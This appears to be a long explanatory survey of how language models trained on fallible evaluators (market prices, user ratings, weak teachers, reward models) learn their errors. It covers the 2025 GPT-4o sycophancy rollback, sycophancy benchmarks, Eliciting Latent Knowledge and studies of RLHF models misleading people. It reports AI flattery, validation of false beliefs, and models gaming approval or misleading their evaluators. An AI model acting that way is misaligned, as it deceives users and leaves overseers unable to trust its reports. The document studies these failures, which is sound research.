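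Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to predict market prices on Polymarket. The training questions were the 512 most heavily traded on the site, each with a short summary of relevant news. The reward was higher the closer the model's forecast came to the market price, which the model didn't see. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 on a scale where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62.

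When Levy trained models on outcomes instead, they ended up answering 50% to every question. The comparison wasn't fair, though, because these questions came from other sites and the models had to look up information in old versions of Wikipedia articles. In a note from October 2026, Levy adds that the training algorithm included a step that later research found to harm calibration, and regrets not removing it from the outcome-based runs.

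A more controlled experiment used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained some models on the correct answers. For others, Levy treated each answer as a percentage probability and replaced it with a random result, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. The models trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right, compared with about 65% for those trained on random results. Models rewarded only for the format of their answers got about 67.5%, so at this scale the random results taught the models nothing useful. However, the experiment assumes that the correct probability is available, and a market price is only an estimate of it.

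Levy's scores on the Polymarket questions also measure closeness to the price, so they don't show that the small model predicts events better than Claude. During training the price is the evaluator, so its errors become part of the target. If the price is 40% and the true chance is 60%, a model that answers 60% loses reward. If a market regularly overprices outsiders, a model can learn to overestimate their chances too.

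The model still had to work out its forecasts from the news summaries, and it forecast poorly when a summary was wrong. One summary contained the false claim that a bet on the collapse of the ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already paid out. The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

### Markets full of similar models

Market prices are accurate partly because traders make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. This works less well if many traders are copies of the same AI model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies traded on which of two answers to a factual question was correct.

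The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. If N forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 1.4, and so are a thousand, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, and a single copy managed 70.2%. A market of 40 copies reached 69.6%. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, but there was no sign that more copies helped.

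Some of the correlation may have come from the market, since each copy saw the current price before it traded. But when copies of Llama answered separately, their errors still had a correlation of about 0.6.

Training on human preferences seems to be one cause. Begin and colleagues compared versions of another model, Tulu 3, before and after a stage that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. They attribute this to the training concentrating a model's answers on the kind that people prefer, so its copies vary less. Between models from different families, the correlation was only 0.40, so ten such forecasters are worth about 2.2 independent ones.

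The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions that language models pick up from similar training text. This overlap may have made the correlations higher than they would be for future events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on real Polymarket questions, without prices or search tools. On questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, the squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62. Three of the four Claude models had training data from after that date, so they may have known some of the answers.

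Part of that correlation is unavoidable. When an event with a 10% chance happens, every good forecaster has a large error, even if they reasoned differently. The correlation is more worrying when the models' forecasts fall on the same side of the market price, because their trades would then push the price in the same direction.

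## How user approval made ChatGPT agree too much

Most conversations with a chatbot, unlike forecasts, are never checked against later events. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job can give the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down long before anyone knows whether the advice was good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after adding these ratings to the rewards it used in training. The updated model agreed with people so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

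### The April 2025 update

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In its longer account, OpenAI explains that an update usually starts as several small changes to training, which staff test separately and then combine in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

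OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version.

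OpenAI had added user ratings because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company calls this an early assessment, and doesn't say what the primary signal measured, how much weight each signal had or which change did the most damage.

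Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test required for the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The warning sounds more specific in press reports than in OpenAI's own account. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that this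 team warned against the release and that management went ahead to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The user trial and the new reward both measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over a behaviour problem even when the user trial looks good.

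Going back to the earlier version did not remove the problem entirely because, as The Decoder points out, that version also had sycophancy issues. The update had strengthened an existing tendency.

### What people reward when they compare answers

Researchers had found a likely source of this tendency two years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a person had chosen the better answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and then used those features to predict people's choices. The predictions were right 71% of the time on new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

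Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but the effect was modest. With everything else equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so they were not choosing agreement over truth in general.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that endorsed it and others that corrected it. The reward model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a related reward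 model to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts.

Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards work the user liked, and the model repeated users' mistakes more often, though it had done both before this training began. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

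The behaviour that alarmed OpenAI was more about emotional support than facts. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found that raters reward this too. In three preference datasets containing requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. This difference seems too small to explain a model that validates almost everything, unless something in training makes it larger.

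### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They used the idealised training described earlier, which reweights an answer with reward r by e^(βr), with a higher β for stronger training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model's possible answers either agree with it or correct it. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

p × m_A / (p × m_A + (1 − p) × m_C)

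where p is their share before training, m_A is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m_C is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common if m_A is larger than m_C, and less common if it is smaller.

Suppose 30% of the original model's answers agree with the user. Every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1.0, every answer that corrects the user gets 0.5, and β is 2. The agreeing answers then have a weight of 0.3 × e², or 2.22, and the correcting ones 0.7 × e¹, or 1.90, so 54% of the trained model's answers agree. With β at 4, 76% would agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time.

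When training is weak, the change in the share of agreeing answers is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Weak training therefore raises sycophancy if answers that agree with the user earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. The formula also shows why a model that is confident in its answer is less likely to become sycophantic. If 1% of the original answers had agreed with the user, the rewards in the example would raise that share to only 2.7% at β = 2.

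Average rewards are a less reliable guide when training is strong, because e^(βr) gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, 90% of correcting answers get 0, and the other 10%, which are unusually good explanations, get 3. Correcting answers average only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2 it falls to 7%, because the trained model mostly writes the excellent corrections. A few exceptionally popular flattering answers could instead increase agreement.

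This arithmetic also suggests how several changes that look harmless could together make a model sycophantic. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the primary reward favours corrections by 1 point, while users' ratings favour agreement by 1.5 points. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, corrections are ahead by 0.5 points overall. A change that lowers that weight to 65% still leaves corrections ahead by about 0.1, so a test of that change would show nothing alarming. A second change of the same size lowers the weight to 50% and puts agreement ahead by 0.25, after which more training produces more sycophancy.

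Raters might favour agreement because they like supportive answers, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button creates this situation, since a user who believes something false rates the answer that confirms or corrects that belief.

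### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can but aren't sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

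With all three reward models, the agreeing answers earned higher average rewards than corrections on 30–40% of the prompts. Corrections earned more on the rest, so these rewards discouraged sycophancy more often than they encouraged it, but a model trained on them could still learn to endorse many mistakes.

Part of the difference may come from style. A model told to support the user probably writes in a warmer and more confident tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Companies often use much larger reward models than these, so the percentage may not apply to ChatGPT.

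The second experiment used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If 30% of the answers agree with the user and the reward model scores all of those above every correction, choosing from four answers raises agreement to 76%, because only one of the four has to agree. If the reward model scores every correction higher instead, agreement falls below 1%.

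Real reward models are less consistent, but the results moved in the predicted directions. Selecting from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher in the first experiment, and less common on the others. This is partly to be expected, because both experiments used the same reward model. But the scores in the first experiment came from answers written to instructions, and they correctly predicted how selection would affect answers that a different model wrote without such instructions.

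Shapira and colleagues also compared that second model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and found that the reinforcement-learned version was more sycophantic. This fits the theory, although a single pair of models can't show how general the effect is.

### A penalty for agreement

If training makes a model more sycophantic because agreement earns too much, the obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from increasing:

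λ = (1/β) × ln(m_A / m_C)

or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, λ is 0.5. Subtracting it gives agreeing and correcting answers the same reward, and agreement stays at 30%. Out of all possible models that are no more sycophantic than the original, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what else the model learned. It does nothing about the 30% that was there before.

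This result is mathematical, and the researchers did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. That finding supports the general idea, but it doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

In practice, a developer would have to know which of the users' beliefs are false, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The developer would also need software that detects agreement, even when an answer only implies it through emphasis. Such software makes mistakes, which a model could learn to exploit during training. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts, which would be too strong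 for some and too weak for others.

### Does the model respond to an audience?

The calculations above don't require a sycophantic model to work out what the user wants to hear. A model can develop a general habit of agreeing without ever representing a rater or anticipating a rating. The model is still rewarded for this habit because people's judgement errs in a predictable way, just as a bettor can profit from a rule without knowing why it works.

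A model actively seeking the user's approval should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly by itself and added a user's claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases.

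This is evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to their audience. Approval may still have shaped their behaviour, because a habit learned from people's ratings would probably persist in private. Both versions of the prompt also said that the score depended only on factual correctness. A model that believed this had no reason to seek approval, so the experiment can't show what a model does when it thinks approval determines its score.

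### When a user's opinion is evidence

A model should sometimes change its answer because a user disagrees. Suppose it is 80% confident in one of two possible answers and the user prefers the other. If users are right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the model's confidence to 73%, and it should keep its answer. If the user is an expert who is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 31%, and it should switch. Sycophancy means giving the user's opinion more weight than Bayes' rule justifies, as Prendergast's yes-men do when they move their reports too far towards the manager's view.

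Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated deference to the user from treating opinions as evidence by varying whose opinion the model saw. They asked models to estimate probabilities for three kinds of uncertain question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would accept it. Each question appeared with no opinion, with an opinion from a named third person, and with the same opinion from the user. If a third person's opinion changes the model's estimate, the model may be treating opinions as evidence. If the estimate shifts further when the same opinion comes from the user, the extra shift is harder to justify.

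The table gives the shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A shift of 0.4 raises a probability from 50% to about 60%.

| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o-mini would have made about four fifths of its shift no matter who held the opinion, so a test that only compared answers with and without the user's opinion would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. Llama shifted almost entirely because the opinion was the user's. The sizes of these shifts depend on how the researchers asked for probabilities. When they took five samples per question, Mistral's shifts fell to 0.03 and 0.21, but the additional shift toward the user's opinion was still significant in every model.

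Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' conclusions followed from their own estimates. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before considering a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence was if the outcome did or didn't happen. They used the answers to calculate what the model should have concluded. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had reacted too little. The researchers regard that reduction as being right for the wrong reason. But their calculation gives the user's opinion no weight, so even reasonable deference counts as a mistake.

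The newer models in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments also distinguished between sources. They followed a false claim more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own belief. The more accurate a source's stated record was, the more often they followed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's. But when a claim had no support, it influenced the models more if it came from the user than if it came from a neutral third person.

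Making a model less sycophantic can make it worse at accepting corrections. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted only 21% of users' suggestions, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is much less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Instructing models not to be sycophantic had a similar side effect, even though the instructions mentioned only users.

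Sycophancy and willingness to accept correction seem to depend on some of the same weights (a model's adjustable numbers). In two small open models with billions of weights, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for those that contributed most to sycophancy and set 1,000 of them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, with little effect on their general abilities. They also became less likely to accept a correction from an expert or a software tool, although the researchers had not used examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

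When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they used new examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same. This suggests that deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections are related but not identical, so it may be possible to train a model to do one without the other.

### Sycophancy in current models

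Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's answer moves towards what the user appears to believe. They wrote 349 factual claims and had language models produce 32 prompts about each, some sceptical and some credulous. They removed prompts that contained new evidence, so that a model would have little reason to change its view. Other language models then read each prompt and each answer and estimated how much the writer of each would pay for a bet that returned $1 if the claim were true.

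The score is the slope between the two estimates in log-odds, multiplied by 100. At 0, the user's apparent belief makes no difference, and at 100 the model's expressed belief moves as far as the user's. The researchers calculated separate scores for conversations and for instructions to carry out a task. These are results for some of the leading models in August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
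|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |

For example, suppose a model would rate a claim at 50% if the user's view had no influence. With a score of 28, it would give a rating of about 40% to a user who seems 20% sure of the claim and about 60% to one who seems 80% sure. With a score of 70, the ratings would be about 27% and 73%. With a score of 1, they would be almost the same.

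All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user gave them a task. A doctor might write that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and ask for a report supporting discharge. A model that would question this claim in conversation may write the report without questioning it. Following a user's premise is often fine, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only instructions where it seemed important to judge the claim accurately. A model can also do the task and point out the mistake. In one example, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign a user had asked for but corrected an exaggerated health statistic in it.

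The ranking of the models hardly depended on which language models judged them, but the sizes of the scores are less certain. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. An overall score near zero may therefore hide some deference on particular kinds of prompt. The test also covers only a single exchange, and a model that ignored good evidence would also get a low score. A comparison like the one between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would be needed to tell whether a low score reflects good judgement.

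Emotional and moral support is harder to measure because there is often no right answer. To get around this, Cheng and colleagues used accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose conflicts in which readers had sided with the writer, then had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards shouldn't clear both people, but the 11 models they tested did so in 48% of the conflicts on average.

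A version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update cleared both sides in 40% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 22%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 15%. GPT-5 did worse with statements containing a doubtful assumption, such as someone's belief that their partner doesn't care about them. It accepted the assumption about 95% of the time, more often than any other model, although OpenAI had advertised it as less sycophantic. All of these models are now at least a year old.

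A model that rarely defers to users on factual questions may still do so on personal ones. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad disabled the weights behind factual sycophancy, they found no consistent reduction in excessive praise or emotional validation. The problem also does not seem to be disappearing as models improve. A Russian news article, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of these weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had become stronger.

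## Models trained by evaluators who can be wrong

When a model repeats a user's wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly without hearing the user's opinion, it may have worked out the right answer and not reported it, or the opinion may have changed what it worked out. The difference matters to anyone who trains a model with imperfect evaluators, because developers may be able to recover the correct answer only if the model formed it.

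### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to illustrate the problem. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show afterwards. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out a sequence of actions whose predicted video the second model scores highly.

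The video can look the same whether a plan keeps the diamond safe or lets a thief take it and make the camera show a false picture. But the predictor could hardly forecast the false picture without accounting for the tampering. To get at that information, Christiano and colleagues consider training a reporter, an extra component that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

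People can give reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that.

| Situation | Person watching | Human simulator | Direct translator |
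|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Theft in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft behind a false picture | Safe | Safe | Stolen |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters get a perfect score, and more examples of the same kind will not distinguish them. If the data also include the third situation with the person's mistaken label, the human simulator scores higher, like the learner that knew the evaluator's rule in the thousand-question example.

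People can produce better labels by operating the vault themselves, trying to fool other people, and then labeling what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would lose points on these labels, but one that simulates a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still get a perfect score. It would fail only later, when the AI system used a trick that depends on something no person understands.

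### Which reporter is simpler?

If both reporters fit the training answers equally well, the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. Developers can influence this by penalising complexity, so Christiano and colleagues ask which reporter is simpler.

The direct translator seems simpler at first. It needs only a mapping from each human concept to the way that concept appears in the predictor's calculations. The human simulator needs all the same concepts, plus a full account of how people reason from one to another.

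However, the human simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, while the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's representation of the world becomes less like ours. If a predictor represents a room only as atoms or physical fields, a rule for counting the people in it could be very long. For a sufficiently large and unfamiliar predictor, simulating a person would eventually be simpler. A model trained on human writing may also have already learned much of what it needs to simulate people, because it has practised predicting what they will say.

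A penalty on computing time should also favour the direct translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already calculated, while the human simulator has to reason from the video each time. But the penalty helps only if the training questions require difficult reasoning, and questions that people can answer confidently may not. Christiano and colleagues found no penalty that worked in every case they could imagine. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%.

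The Alignment Research Center, the research group that published the report, later held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. A video of a safe diamond and a video from a hacked camera can be identical, so a human simulator answers the same way in both cases, while a direct translator can distinguish them. Rewarding sensitivity would therefore favour the translator, although a reporter might also earn the reward by reacting to some irrelevant difference between the two cases.

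Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer who had to use such a system today should train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that reports something no person would have noticed is unlikely to be simulating a person. This reasoning fails if the training also rewards reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with each other.

### Weak teachers and strong students

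The vault is a thought experiment about a model more capable than the people who train it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a smaller version at OpenAI, with weak models in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers and had it label new questions, on which it made mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

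(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also get 60% right and recover none of it.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task most like ordinary training on human feedback, where they usually recovered about 10%.

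These large models had probably already read human answers to similar questions, which could have made it too easy to bring out what they knew. Burns and colleagues therefore also tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled the training pictures and was right 56.6% of the time. The best student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same model trained on correct labels.

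The students' rate of agreement with their teachers shows that they did copy some mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 85%. Agreeing with every correct label accounts for only 70 of the 85 points, so the student must be repeating at least half of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

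To reduce the copying, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's initial predictions being good, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. The researchers found no method that worked consistently in all three settings.

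Larger students also repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human teachers. The students had no practice predicting a small language model's mistakes, whereas models that learn from human writing get a lot of practice predicting people.

### Mistakes that a student can copy

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. In one of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student could use every feature its teacher used, so it could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with random ones at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they combined the two kinds, the student still learned the teacher's mistakes but not the random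 ones.

They also tried making the teacher very easy to copy. To each question, they added a sentence in which the speaker gave the teacher's answer as their own opinion and asked for the student's. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the extra reward for confidence, it was only about 5%, compared with 80% on the original questions. The added sentence resembles those in sycophancy tests. When the labels always match the stated view, training on such prompts doesn't reward a model for using any other information.

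*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains that a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews and wrongly marks "not bad" as negative, but marks "pretty good" correctly. A student that represents the two phrases in nearly the same way can copy the mistake only by also getting "pretty good" wrong, which training penalises. If the student can easily separate the phrases, it can copy the mistake without making the second error.

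Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple kind of student, such as one that fits a linear function to a fixed set of features. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. A teacher's error divides into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the basic case,

teacher's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

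student's error = representable part + A

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits the first part of the teacher's error in full and filters out the second. It therefore beats its teacher only if the part it filters out is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

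A developer who has only the teachers' labels can't tell which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds that have the same questions, teachers' labels and resulting students, and differ only in the unknown truth. Training on the first teacher's labels produces a student whose error is 1 higher than the teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without any correct answers, no method can do better than a coin toss in both worlds at deciding whether the training helped. Some correct labels can make it possible to tell. The number needed to choose between teachers depends partly on how many teachers there are, but not on how many features the student has.

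These results cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. They still show why a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to what its student will learn. (Whether different teachers share their errors also matters, and it matters even more when a model provides its own labels.)

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

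Burns and colleagues' teachers labelled a fixed set of questions, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and can search for whatever earns approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects people's judgement.

The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on people's judgements, one on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on evaluations of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, a simple stand-in for a human evaluator gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know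 whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| | General reward, questions | Specific reward, questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they approved, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

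Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The evaluators spent slightly more time on programs written after training than on earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training, but a later check of their code casts doubt on that. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the model saw only the first few hundred words of each passage, and that the reward model saw none of the passage. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model could not check answers against the passage, so it could judge them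 by little except how convincing they sounded. In the critics' rerun of the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passages explains most of the improvement, but not every difference from the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming setting, the model's input cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it is unclear how much that contributed.

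Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates real evaluators, who don't have time to check a long article. Some evaluators do work this way, but the experiment then shows what happens when an evaluator lacks the information to recognise a right answer. It provides little evidence about evaluators who have that information and still make mistakes. The size of the gap in the table is probably not typical of commercial training.

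Even a careful evaluator may be unable to judge some work reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe consists of loosely defined tasks whose results people can't reliably check. Human approval of that work doesn't indicate that it is correct, so training on approval isn't enough. As alternatives, the paper considers improving the reward, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can check, or relying on models to apply what they learn from easier tasks to harder ones.

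Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs from the models' internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. It did hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models, possibly because these models could not distinguish their wrong outputs from their correct ones. The question-answering models had usually not seen the relevant part of the passage, and a small model may be unable to determine whether its program works.

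### Alice, Bob and a probe for the truth

A cleaner test requires a model that certainly has the right answer but gives a wrong one. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The training label was correct if the question mentioned Alice, but followed a rule that produced plausible mistakes if it mentioned Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model should label 23 + 45 = 78 false for Alice and true for Bob.

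The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the numbers a model produces at one of its internal layers. These probes learned to predict the right answer on Alice's questions. On those questions, the right answer is also the model's output, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. The same ambiguity arises for a reporter trained only on situations that people understand. Testing the probes on Bob's questions can show which one they learned, because there the right answer and the model's output can differ.

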